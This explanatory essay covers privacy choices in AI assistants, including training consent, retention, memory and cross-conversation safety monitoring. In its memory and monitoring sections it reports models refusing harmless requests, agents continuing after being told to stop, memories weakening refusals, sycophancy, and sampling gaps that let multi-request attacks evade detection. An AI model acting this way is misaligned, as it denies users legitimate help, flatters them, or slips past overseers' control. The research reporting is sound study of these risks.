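The layout of a consent prompt can also determine whether people allow training on their data. In 2025, Anthropic showed existing users a prominent "Accept" button for its new terms, with a smaller training switch below that was already on. Someone who clicked "Accept" to get back to work, without turning off the switch, also allowed training. A fairer screen would ask about training separately, with two equally prominent buttons and neither option preselected.

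Google warned Barlow that people review some chats and said which setting would stop this, but Barlow discovered the effect on chat history only after going to turn the setting off. When companies tell people how to refuse data sharing, they should also say in the same prompt what people would lose. Google has used a better default for audio and video from Gemini's live conversations, which it doesn't use for training unless the person turns on a separate setting.

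A provider has good reason to want training data, and it will collect less if the training switch is off by default. But if people allow training only because they missed a switch that was on by default, the provider hasn't learned what they want. When it later compares users who refuse with users who don't, the second group will include many who would have refused if asked clearly.

### Paid plans and business accounts

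Paying for a personal account doesn't necessarily buy more privacy. *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (anoni.net community, 2026) reports that Google's help pages, checked in early November, made no distinction between free and paid plans in the training rules. Businesses usually get better terms. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, do not train on their business customers' data by default, so an employee's questions at work may have more protection from training than the same person's questions at home.

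But on a business account, the employer may also be able to read temporary chats. Owners of Claude's business accounts can export their staff's incognito chats, and an organisation on the Enterprise plan can keep them for longer than 30 days. ChatGPT Enterprise customers can retrieve temporary chats for 30 days through a legal compliance tool, even if they have set a different retention period for other chats. If an employee asks about a medical condition in a temporary chat, their employer may be able to read it even though it doesn't appear in the employee's sidebar.

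The employer can also decide whether employees have a private mode. In June 2026, Google introduced settings that let administrators allow or block temporary chats and conversation deletion in Gemini (*Control whether your users can have temporary chats and delete conversations*, 2026). Some employers are legally required to keep records, so a provider can't always let every employee delete them. But it can show employees who has access to a chat before they type anything.

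### Advertisements and message limits

Google said in August 2026 that it does not use Gemini chats to show people ads. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. During the test, people on the free plan could turn ads off, but they then got fewer free messages a day. They could instead keep the ads and turn off ad personalisation, which did not reduce their message allowance.

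Someone who turns off personalisation withholds data but still sees the advertisements that pay for the service. Giving that person a smaller allowance would penalise them for choosing privacy, and the provider should avoid it even if personalised advertisements earn more. Turning off advertisements altogether removes the revenue, whatever happens to the person's data. The provider can then give a smaller allowance in exchange for a service without advertisements, much as it might charge for a subscription.

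Even a lower message limit can affect safety, because a person who runs out of messages halfway through describing their symptoms may leave with an incomplete answer. A provider that lowers the limit should still let people finish an urgent conversation.

### When a court overrides a retention period

A court can override the retention period a provider promises. In May 2025, a judge hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order included chats that users had deleted and temporary chats that would normally have disappeared within 30 days. It applied to the free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and to business customers using OpenAI's API without a zero data retention agreement, but not to the Enterprise and Edu plans.

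OpenAI opposed the order and said it stored the preserved data separately, with access limited to a small legal and security team. Its duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep some data from the months before. So for about four and a half months, pressing "delete" did not delete people's data as the product described.

No settings page could have prevented this, but customers with zero data retention were better protected because OpenAI held no copy of their chats for the order to preserve. To make a firm promise, a provider should therefore collect less or delete sooner. If it does keep a copy, it should mention next to the stated retention period that a legal order could extend it. The order is also a reason to keep safety copies only briefly, since a copy kept for two months exposes more conversations to a future court order or a thief than one kept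 for three days.

### A procedure for separating the switches

A design team can carry out the separation before launch, and repeat it whenever it adds a feature.

1. List every feature that a person might notice losing. The list should include small ones, such as custom instructions, file creation and the ability to continue yesterday's chat, as well as the choice of model and any protections.

2. For each feature, record what data it needs, where the data has to be and for how long. "Needs history" is too vague. Reading an email, for example, requires access to the mailbox and enough temporary storage to write the answer, but no permission for training or human review.

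3. Remove every dependency that the record doesn't support. In practice, this often means replacing a single store of "activity" with data that carries its own list of permitted uses. When the training system requests a chat, the storage system checks whether the user has allowed training, and when the history page requests the same chat, it checks the permission for history. Turning off one use then leaves the others alone. The refusal has to stay with the data when a user saves a temporary chat, clicks a feedback button or connects an app, and the service should ask again before any of these actions permits a new use.

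4. Test the switches one at a time. Testers can open a new account, turn off a single permission and try every feature on the list. If Gmail disappears when they turn off training, the team has either missed a real need or left an old dependency in place. They should also try combinations, because a user may want memory without training, or connected apps without history.

5. State the remaining loss beside the switch, before the person uses it. For history, the text could read: "You won't be able to reopen new chats. Your apps, instructions and choice of model will stay the same. We'll keep a copy for 30 days to look for serious misuse, and staff may read it. A court could require us to keep it longer." For training it could be much shorter: "Nothing else will change."

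The last sentence is a useful target for the engineers. If they can't truthfully put it next to the training switch, they should find out which feature makes it false and return to the third step.

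## Giving good and safe answers without memory

When training, history and memory have separate switches, someone can refuse memory and keep everything else. They lose only what memory added to the answers, which may be a lot or nothing, depending on the question. But memory can also make answers worse, so a designer should try to replace only its useful effects.

### How memory reaches the model

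A fact from an old conversation reaches a new one in four steps:

1. Writing: a model picks out facts that look worth keeping and turns them into short statements. From the conversation about meals, it might write "has chronic kidney disease" and "dislikes fish".
2. Storing: the service saves these statements in the person's account, separately from the conversation.
3. Retrieving: when the person starts a new conversation, the service chooses which statements to use. Some systems compare the meaning of the question with the meaning of each statement and take the closest matches. Others take everything.
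4. Inserting: the service adds the chosen statements to the prompt, usually to the system prompt, and the model generates an answer from the whole text.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT can write memories after each message, while Claude writes them at the end of a session. The large assistants usually insert the same set of memories at the start of every conversation, so the prompt may include a user's kidney disease even when they ask for a birthday poem. Retrieving only the memories closest in meaning to the question avoids this, but it can miss an important fact. For example, a question about ibuprofen for a sore knee may match a note about a running injury more closely than one about kidney disease.

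Turning memory off stops all four steps, while ChatGPT's personalised temporary chat stops only the first two.

Even with memory on, which is the default, the model can give an unsafe answer about ibuprofen. It may never have recorded a user's kidney disease, its note may be out of date, or it may ignore the note even when it's in the prompt.

### What people lose without memory

PersistBench contains 500 test cases, including 100 questions that a stored fact helps to answer. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on these questions with about ten memories in the prompt. The models failed to use all the relevant memories in a median of 16.5% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 2% and Llama 4 Maverick in 59%.

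The same researchers also ran an experiment that came close to turning memory off. They filtered out memories that weren't similar enough to the question, then made the filter stricter. At the strictest setting, few useful memories got through, and the average failure rate on these questions rose from 20% to 97%.

That is a large loss, but only on questions the researchers chose because memory helps with them. Someone who asks how a mortgage works or wants a paragraph translated may lose nothing. In many other cases, the person can make up for the loss by typing a sentence of context.

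People also don't always want an assistant to use what it remembers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) showed users answers that drew in different ways on what the assistant remembered about them, and used their preferences to train a model that judges whether and how a memory should affect an answer.

### How harmless memories can weaken refusals

Memory can make an assistant more willing to help with something dangerous, even if nothing in the memory is dangerous. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces PS-Bench, a benchmark that measures this effect. The researchers gave five models harmful requests from five existing safety tests, covering subjects such as self-harm, financial crime and abuse. Each model answered once with no information about the user and again with three memories from the user's everyday conversations about things like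 work and hobbies. The researchers repeated the test with memories on five memory systems, and an automatic judge counted the unsafe answers.

| Model | Unsafe answers without memory | Unsafe answers with memory, across five systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% to 29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% to 29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% to 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% to 22.2% |
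| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% to 30.9% |

Unsafe answers also increased for requests that could endanger the user. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave unsafe answers to 1% of self-harm requests without memory and 20% to 40% with it.

Guo and colleagues call the proposed cause "intent legitimation", meaning that the memories provide an innocent reason for the request. In one of their examples, the assistant remembered a user's hiking trips, so it treated a harmful request as a question about campfires and gave detailed instructions. It refused the request when it didn't have those memories.

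Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, the researchers added harmless conversations about a single theme, such as money trouble or loneliness. Unsafe answers rose mainly for requests related to that theme, so prompt length alone can't explain the increase. In the other, they examined Qwen3-8B's internal activity as it processed harmful requests. Without memory, this activity resembled that for other malicious requests, and adding memories made it more like the activity for harmless ones.

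The effect also varied between users. When the researchers reworded the requests to fit each user's life, unsafe answers rose most for a fictional user who had lost family and friends and relied on the assistant for emotional support, and only slightly for one whose conversations were mostly about daily routines. If real users show the same pattern, memory increases unsafe answers most for some of the people in greatest need of protection.

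These percentages don't show how often memory causes harm in everyday use, because every request in the test was harmful. The models tested are at least a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. Part of the conversation history was synthetic, and the test covered single requests, not long exchanges. The automatic judge agreed closely with human reviewers in a small check.

A provider can reduce unsafe answers without removing memory. The researchers had the assistant look for memories that might make a request seem acceptable, then reminded it not to use personal information to justify unsafe help. For GPT-4o-mini, this cut unsafe answers by about 27% on average across three memory systems, and with two of them, unsafe answers became less common than without memory. But with the third system, the assistant also became noticeably worse at answering ordinary questions about the user's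 past.

### Flattery, irrelevant facts and old records

Memory can also lead an assistant to tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Jain, Park and colleagues tested this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025). For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, about 90 each on average. The researchers condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile, then asked five models for advice about ten personal conflicts, with and without the profile.

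The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that this person had done anything wrong. Without context, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such answers 30% of the time, and a memory profile raised the rate by 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change with a profile.

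The raw conversations raised the rate by 2 to 12 points in the three models that changed, much less than the profiles did. This may be because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which Jain and colleagues suspect mattered more than the facts. If so, a service could keep the facts and drop the instruction. The researchers built their own memory system because they couldn't test the commercial ones directly, so the size of the effect may differ in real products.

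PersistBench tests sycophancy differently, by pairing a factual question with a memory of what the user believes about the subject. It also tests for leakage, where a memory from one part of a person's life distorts an answer about another. For example, an answer about back pain might bring up the user's failed exams. The median failure rate across the 18 models was 53% for leakage and about 97% for sycophancy. GPT-5.2 did best, failing 4% of the leakage tests and 59% of the sycophancy tests, while Gemini 3 Pro failed 60% and 100%.

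These rates are high partly because the researchers used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted a case as a failure if any of the model's three answers was bad. But memory appears to cause much of the failure. When the researchers replaced the memories with those from another test case, leakage fell to between a half and a twelfth of its former rate. Sycophancy also fell substantially when they removed the memories.

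The strict threshold that made assistants miss 97% of the useful memories also ended leakage and cut sycophancy from 88% to 14%. Organising the memories may reduce leakage while losing fewer useful ones. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that with restructured memories, assistants used the helpful ones at least as well as systems that retrieve only some. Restructuring cut leakage by an average of only 8% across seven models, compared with inserting every memory, so most of the leakage remained.

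The risk can also grow as an assistant stores more. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied office assistants that handled thousands of messages for a medical practice, a university registrar and employees of Enron. Counting mistakes over time would have been misleading, because Enron's emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse, and assistants without memory also made more mistakes over time. So after every 200 messages, the researchers gave each assistant the same 40 requests, with and without its memory. They counted a violation only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and the unsafe content came from memory.

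In the medical and university tests, assistants that searched widely through old records reached violation rates of about 30% to 50%. Assistants that remembered only recent messages stayed at about 10% to 20%, no matter how much history had built up. These rates are for requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot run, but a random set of requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

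The worst failures in the medical practice involved giving one patient's details to another, which is less likely when an assistant serves one person. But outdated memories are a risk for any user. In one case, the assistant used an old postal code from memory even though a message had corrected it. An assistant could make the same mistake with a medicine that someone stopped taking last year.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor that checks the retrieved memories before the model answers. It caught at least 97% of violations, but roughly half of its warnings were false alarms. The responses they suggest after a warning include answering without memory. A service that already answers well without memory for people who refuse it could use the same method to protect everyone else.

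### When knowing the person makes advice safer

Most of these tests, which seem to favour turning memory off, measured whether the assistant would do something it shouldn't do for anyone, not whether its advice was safe for the particular person asking.

Kempermann and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro common questions about health and money without telling them anything about the user. Another model scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7. When the scoring model also knew nothing about the user, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". When it had the profile of a highly vulnerable user, such as someone with little money, poor health and nobody to help, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For people with few vulnerabilities, the scores stayed the same or rose.

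*Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models give safer answers when they have information about the person asking. Its benchmark, PENGUIN, has 14,000 scenarios in areas such as health, relationships and money. Six models answered each question twice, once with only the question and once with up to ten facts about the person, including their age, job, health and emotional state. With these facts, the average safety score rose from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5.

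The benchmark favours answers that use the profile, because the score includes how well an answer fits the user. The researchers also wrote many of the questions to sound ordinary but be risky for that user. The result is still good evidence that context helps with risky personal questions, but the gain would probably be smaller across all the questions people ask.

Facts about a user don't make answers safer if the model doesn't use them. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* introduced U-SafeBench, which gave 18 models a user's medical condition or criminal record along with a request that was dangerous for that user. In one example, a person with depression asks how much of a sleeping pill would be dangerous. On average, the models refused only 18.6% of such requests, and 10.3% of those that posed risks to physical health.

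The best performer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8%. Its score rose to 83.5% when the researchers had it first list what it should avoid telling this user, then write the answer using that list. Across the 15 models that could follow such instructions, the average rose only from 21.3% to 28.0%. All of these models are now old, and refusal is a crude measure of safety. Refusing to discuss painkillers with a kidney patient is safer than recommending ibuprofen, but explaining why they should avoid ibuprofen is better.

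### Why neither mode is safer overall

The two groups of studies fit together because they measure different dangers.

| Danger | Usual effect of memory | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with a harmful request | More likely | Guo and colleagues |
| Agreeing with a user who is wrong | More likely in several models | Jain and colleagues, Pulipaka and colleagues |
| Using irrelevant or outdated facts | More likely | Pulipaka and colleagues, Al-Tawaha and colleagues |
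| Giving advice that is dangerous for this person | Less likely if the model has the right facts and uses them | Wu and colleagues |

A provider therefore has no basis for a general warning that answers are less safe without memory, and users have no reason to assume that a private chat is safer. This is why parity has to hold separately for each kind of safety.

The same remembered fact can make an assistant safer in one case and less safe in another. A memory that someone has depression should make an assistant more careful with a question about sleeping pills. But if PS-Bench's explanation of the cause is correct, that memory could also make a request about self-harm seem more understandable, and so make the assistant more likely to answer it.

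Turning memory off in a private mode removes the first three dangers, to the extent that memory caused them, without further work. The designer can then concentrate on the fourth, where the user can usually supply the missing information.

When deciding whether to trust what a user says, the assistant should consider who would be harmed if it were false. If someone says they have healthy kidneys, the assistant can generally believe them, because they would be the one harmed by a lie. But if it would otherwise refuse to explain how to open a neighbour's door unnoticed, it should still refuse when the user claims to be a locksmith, because a lie could harm the neighbour.

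### Asking one or two questions first

The simplest replacement for memory is to ask users for the relevant facts. Wu and colleagues built a system called RAISE that does this without retraining the model. Before anyone uses it, a planning program works out which facts matter most for different kinds of question and in what order to ask for them. When a user asks something similar, the system follows the stored plan and answers only once it has enough information. It asked an average of 2.7 questions and raised safety scores by up to 31.6% compared with answering straight away. Real people may skip questions or misunderstand them, so the gain in practice could be smaller.

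People seem willing to share the right facts. Kempermann and colleagues showed regular users of AI assistants a list of 14 personal details and asked which they would be most likely to mention when seeking advice. They separately asked professionals which details mattered most for safety. On health topics, the two groups' top fives had an average of 4.5 details in common. But choosing from a list is easier than realising, while typing about a sore knee, that kidneys are relevant. A question from the assistant can remind the user of such details, as the list did in the study.

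Asking users for details won't recover everything. When the researchers added five of those details to the prompts, safety scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to nearly 4 out of 7. That was still about a point below the score from a judge that had no information about the user. One likely reason is that the judge scoring these answers had the full profile, while the model had only part of it. No experts checked the automatic judge's scores, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

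An assistant should ask a question only if wrong advice could cause serious harm and the person's reply could change that advice, because constant questions would soon become tiresome. It doesn't need to ask about someone's health before suggesting a film, or about their kidney health if they have already described it. If someone may be in immediate danger, it should first tell them what to do, then ask questions.

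For the ibuprofen question, the assistant can cover most of the risk in one message by asking, "Do you have kidney, heart or stomach problems, take any other medicines, or could you be pregnant?" If the person mentions kidney disease, the assistant should advise against taking ibuprofen unless their doctor agrees, explain why, and suggest asking a doctor or pharmacist about paracetamol instead. If nothing on the list applies, the assistant can give ordinary advice about the dose and how long to take it.

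The assistant should also ask in a way that respects the person's choice of a private mode. They can answer "yes, one of those" without naming the illness, and the assistant can still advise them to check with a pharmacist before taking the drug. The service shouldn't save the reply as a memory or use it for training. Explaining the reason for the question also helps, since someone who has just turned memory off may otherwise wonder why the assistant wants their medical history.

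### Letting users keep their own profile

Someone with a long-term illness may not want to answer the same question every month. They could instead keep a short profile on their phone or computer and attach it when they need it. Claude's profile preferences already do part of this, since they work in incognito chats, but Anthropic stores them and they apply to every chat. A profile that the user holds would work differently:

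1. The user writes a few facts in the app, under headings such as health, money and work. The app stores them only on the device.
2. When the user asks about a medicine, the app offers to attach the health section. It makes this suggestion on the device, so the provider doesn't learn what else is in the profile.
3. The user sees the exact text, edits it if necessary and agrees to send it.
4. The app adds the text to the prompt for this chat. The provider deletes its copy when it deletes the chat, and doesn't use it for training or memory.

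In the ibuprofen case, the health section might contain "chronic kidney disease" and a list of current medicines. The assistant can then warn about the risk to the kidneys in its first answer, without asking any questions. It could also notice that one of the medicines, which the user might not have known to mention, makes ibuprofen riskier.

The evidence for this design is indirect, but the studies of memory suggest what to put in such a profile. Separate sections should reduce leakage, because the health section never enters a conversation about a job application. The profile should contain facts and practical limits, such as an allergy or a monthly budget. It should leave out opinions and flattering self-descriptions, because PersistBench found that assistants often deferred to memories about a user's beliefs, identity or expertise. Judging by the experiment with students, the instruction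 that accompanies the profile is safer if it says "Use this only where it affects the answer" rather than "personalise your response".

It would also help to pin a user's memory profile to the top of the conversation and show which details the assistant used, as Jain and colleagues suggest. The user could then see, for example, that an old prescription had affected the answer, and correct it. With ordinary memory, people often can't tell which details affected an answer.

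A profile stored on the user's device still reaches the provider if the user attaches it to a question and the model runs on the provider's servers. The app should display a notice about this when the user attaches the profile. A profile on a phone can also endanger someone whose partner knows the phone's password, so the app should lock the profile separately and never pressure anyone to create one. People who can't risk keeping a written record can still answer questions during the chat.

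### Answering cautiously when circumstances are unknown

Some people will neither attach a profile nor answer the assistant's questions, so it has to respond without knowing who is asking. Refusing is the easy way to avoid blame, but it could deny people help with harmless requests. In U-SafeBench, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused dangerous requests more often than most of the models tested, but it also refused about 36% of requests that were harmless for the person asking.

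A better answer covers the main possibilities. For the ibuprofen question, it could explain that a healthy adult can usually take the drug for a few days at the dose on the packet, but should ask a doctor or pharmacist about taking it daily for two weeks. It should then warn people to ask before taking any if they have kidney disease, heart failure or a history of stomach ulcers, are pregnant, or take blood thinners. This gives a healthy reader useful advice and lets someone with kidney disease see that the warning applies to them without revealing anything.

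A warning has to come early and name the conditions it applies to. "Consult a professional if you have any concerns" wouldn't help someone who has no concerns because they don't know that ibuprofen affects the kidneys. The warning should also be short enough that people read it. A list of thirty side effects would include the kidneys, but it would make the one fact that matters to this person hard to find.

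People in a crisis may hide what is wrong, so the assistant shouldn't make its caution depend on their replies. Someone who asks how much of a sleeping pill would be dangerous might be a worried parent or thinking of suicide. Either way, the assistant can explain how to take the medicine safely and what to do after an overdose, leave out the dangerous amount, and ask directly whether the person is thinking of hurting themselves. It can also include a crisis line, since a worried parent loses very little by reading one more sentence.

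## Noticing danger and misuse across conversations that are not kept

An assistant can answer one question about sleeping pills carefully without knowing anything about the person. It could do better if it knew that the same person had written about a bereavement three weeks ago and about feeling like a burden last Tuesday. Neither remark would have stood out on its own. Asking questions can replace memory when someone wants advice about ibuprofen, but it is much less reliable for noticing this kind of danger and useless against deliberate misuse.

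### How weak signs add up

Suppose one user in 1,000 is at serious risk of self-harm. A service can recognise five signs of this, each three times as likely to appear in the conversations of a user at risk as in anyone else's. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest to apply with odds. The odds that a user is at risk start at 1 to 999, and each sign that appears multiplies them by three. This assumes that the signs are independent within each group, meaning that showing one sign doesn't make a user more likely to show another.

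| Signs seen | Odds of being at risk | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 3 to 999 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 9 to 999 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 27 to 999 | 2.6% |
| 4 | 81 to 999 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 243 to 999 | 19.6% |

If the five signs appear in five separate conversations and the service keeps nothing between them, its estimate starts at 0.1% each time and never rises above 0.3%. If it keeps a count of the signs, its estimate reaches about 20%.

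Even at 20%, four out of five alarms are false. A one-in-five chance of being right is enough to justify asking how the person is and showing a helpline number, which barely inconveniences the other four people, but it would not justify calling the police.

Real signs are rarely independent. Someone who sleeps badly is also more likely to write about exhaustion, whether or not they are at risk, so the second sign adds less evidence than the table implies. But one strong sign can be enough. A remark that people at risk are 1,000 times more likely to make than other people raises the probability of risk from 0.1% to about 50%. A service that keeps nothing can therefore still respond to an explicit statement, or to several weaker signs in one long conversation, but it misses danger that shows only in faint signs spread over weeks.

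Counting signs across conversations also reduces privacy. To count to five, the service has to record the first sign, when the probability that a person is at risk is only 0.3%, so about 997 of every 1,000 people with a first record would not be at risk. A provider can record fewer of these people by waiting for a stronger sign before it records anything, but then it will miss people whose signs all stay weak.

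Evidence of misuse accumulates in a similar way. Anthropic gives the example of attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of one request, hoping one will get past a model's safeguards. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes others who coordinate across accounts or disguise an attack as routine research. It also mentions that, even without a malicious user, an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself) may keep going after the user has told it to stop.

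*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's September threat report. In an operation against roughly 50 organisations, one agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Checking one request at a time would catch only fragments of such an operation.

### Four designs

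The running total in the table is a single number, so a service could keep that number and delete all the text. This would be very private, but neither the user nor a reviewer could check the number and discover, for example, that one of the "signs" was a line from a song. A score also can't help when a message becomes suspicious only in hindsight. A question about a company's computer network may look routine until a later request shows what it was for, and by then the service has deleted the question.

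Designers therefore have to decide how much to keep, and where.

| Design | What the service stores | Who can read it | What it can detect | What the person who refuses loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep nothing | No text, though perhaps the results of safety checks | Nobody, after the answer | Danger visible within one conversation | Protection from danger that builds up slowly |
| Keep a short note | A few facts, for a limited time | The model, and staff if the provider allows it | Signs that looked important when they appeared | Part of the refusal, because the provider holds a sensitive note |
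| Keep the content with the provider | Prompts and answers, often for 30 days | Automated systems, and approved staff after an alert | Patterns that emerge only in hindsight, even across accounts | The refusal of storage |
| Keep the content with the customer | Prompts and answers, in the customer's own cloud storage | The customer's staff and the provider's automated systems | Similar patterns, at least within one customer's traffic | Nothing to the provider's staff, but possibly privacy from an employer |

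Short notes work well for tracking danger to the user, because a model can often recognise a remark about despair as relevant when it appears. Misuse is harder to capture in a note, because a careful attacker tries to make each request look irrelevant. This is probably why OpenAI uses notes for people in distress, while both OpenAI and Anthropic want their systems to have access to the full text when looking for attacks.

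Services rarely keep no data at all. Even under a zero data retention agreement, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers so that it can enforce its rules. A result such as "possible fraud" reveals far less than the conversation, but a series of results forms a limited record of someone's behaviour over time. Some features also override the agreement. If a customer uploads a file for repeated use, for example, Anthropic stores it until the customer deletes it.

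OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build on its models, has similar limits. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse, and customers need its approval to keep their prompts and answers out of those logs. Its systems may also hold encrypted data derived from a prompt for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests.

Zero data retention has an exception for child abuse images that customers can't switch off. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it scans images and files with a classifier when they arrive. If the classifier detects possible abuse, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review. Because classifiers make mistakes, the reviewer may see an innocent picture. A provider with this exception can't promise that nobody will ever see a customer's data.

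### Safety summaries for people in danger

In May 2026 OpenAI described safety summaries, which are short, factual notes that ChatGPT can draw on later. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them about earlier remarks that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped OpenAI decide when the model should write a note, how much of the earlier conversation it should cover and how long ChatGPT should take it into account. If a later request raises a serious concern, ChatGPT can use the note to calm the situation, withhold harmful details or direct the person to help.

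A safety summary is a form of memory, and ordinary memories can make a model more willing to help with a harmful request. To get the opposite effect, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to treat the summaries as a reason for caution and kept them out of general personalisation.

OpenAI tested the change on conversations written to resemble high-risk situations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. In single long conversations, where ChatGPT needs no stored note, OpenAI's wider update improved safe responses by 50% and 16%, respectively.

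OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. If the 39% is a relative improvement, safe responses might have risen from 70% to 97%, or from 20% to 28%. OpenAI also chose difficult cases and tested its own product. The results are good evidence that a short note can carry useful information from one conversation to another, but they don't measure how many people such notes protect in ordinary use.

The notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, across more than 4,000 evaluations. The accuracy score is more worrying, because a false note could make ChatGPT treat an innocent person with suspicion in later conversations. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers generated with and without the notes. If that holds up outside OpenAI's tests, the extra protection barely reduces helpfulness for people who aren't in danger.

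### Should the notes survive a refusal of memory?

OpenAI deliberately leaves safety context on when people turn memory off, and tells them so on its help page about temporary chats.

The argument for keeping safety notes when memory is off is that everyone should get equal protection. Someone might turn memory off to stop an illness from coming up in front of a colleague, without meaning to give up help in a crisis. If safety notes depended on memory, that person would lose that help too. People who hide their distress may also be more likely to choose a private mode, so a service that protected only people who share everything would miss them. When the danger is to someone else, that person never agreed to less protection.

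A person who turns memory off has asked the service not to carry information from one conversation to the next, but OpenAI may still carry some of the most sensitive information there is, such as a note suggesting that the person is suicidal. *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025), a September 2025 post by OpenAI's chief executive, described conversations with AI as perhaps "one of the most personally sensitive accounts you'll ever have" and acknowledged that the company's principles conflict. Such a note could do great damage if it leaked or a court demanded it. Some people who learn about the notes may also stop mentioning despair to the assistant, and would then get less help than from a service that kept nothing.

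Keeping safety notes about people who have refused memory also conflicts with the condition that a private mode should stop collecting the data people have refused to share. Treating the notes as a separate data permission resolves much of this conflict. Someone who refuses memory is then refusing only one use of earlier conversations, and the provider can honour that while keeping a note for safety. The provider must explain this before the person chooses, because a switch labelled "memory" with no explanation suggests that nothing carries over.

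Whether people should be able to refuse the notes as well depends on who would be harmed. Adults can generally decline medical monitoring, and they should be able to decline notes about danger to themselves. The provider could wait a few days before stopping the notes, so that nobody loses protection because of a decision made at the worst point in a crisis. Some people will still refuse and come to harm that a note might have prevented, which is a serious drawback of respecting their choice. Notes about danger to others should continue even if the user refuses, because the people they protect have no say in that decision.

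A temporary chat in ChatGPT can use safety context from earlier conversations, but OpenAI's help page doesn't make clear whether temporary chats can also add to that context. If they can't, ChatGPT will never have earlier context to draw on for someone who uses only temporary chats, even with the protection switched on.

### The 2026 dispute over data retention

Anthropic first dealt with misuse that spans requests by keeping their content. On 9 June 2026 it designated Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as "Covered Models", meaning models powerful enough to need extra safeguards. Both share an underlying model, but Fable has additional protections, especially in cybersecurity and biology, and is generally available. Only approved partners can use Mythos.

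Anthropic required 30 days of retention for all prompts and answers on these models, wherever customers used them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* noted that the rule overrode earlier zero-retention agreements. A bank or hospital that insisted on zero retention could keep using earlier Claude models, but not the new ones. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the same default applies to Fable 5.1, designated on 31 August, and Fable 5.2, designated on 9 November. Without an alternative, those customers would have fallen further behind with each release.

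By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can read it through a controlled route, for example after an automated system flags something, and a log they can't alter records each time they look. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires longer storage.

Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reported that customers objected anyway. Many in regulated industries have to notify their own customers and update contracts whenever another company holds their data. Some also handle material, such as privileged legal documents, that only particular people may see. Anthropic's reviewers work for another company, so they aren't among those people, however carefully they treat the material.

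On 19 August OpenAI previewed an alternative, Private Safety Processing (PSP), meant to detect patterns of misuse without giving its staff access to customers' content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) directly contrasted it with Anthropic's rule. OpenAI's post, without naming Anthropic, mentioned "recent frontier-model deployments" that required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content.

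Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's analysis of OpenAI's terms and implementation guide, explains how the version with customer-controlled storage works:

1. A safety classifier picks out an exchange, or a sampling rule selects it.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage. The customer must not delete them for 30 days.
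3. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to where each record is, but no copy of the content.
4. Automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert, without the text.

The customer can investigate the alert in its own systems. If it thinks OpenAI made a mistake, it can share the relevant content in an appeal.

The first step limits what the system can find. If it stores only suspicious exchanges and a sample of the rest, an attack made entirely of ordinary-looking requests may leave few records to connect. If the system samples 1% of exchanges at random and an attacker needs five requests, none of which triggers the classifier, there is a 95% chance that it stores none of them. It would do much better against an attack that takes thousands of requests, so detection depends heavily on both the sampling rate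 and the number of requests.

Anthropic changed its own policy less than two weeks after OpenAI's preview. On 1 September it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had developed with more than 100 customers. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that customers can keep their data in cloud storage they control, encrypted with their own keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials and attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities. Alerts go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate them.

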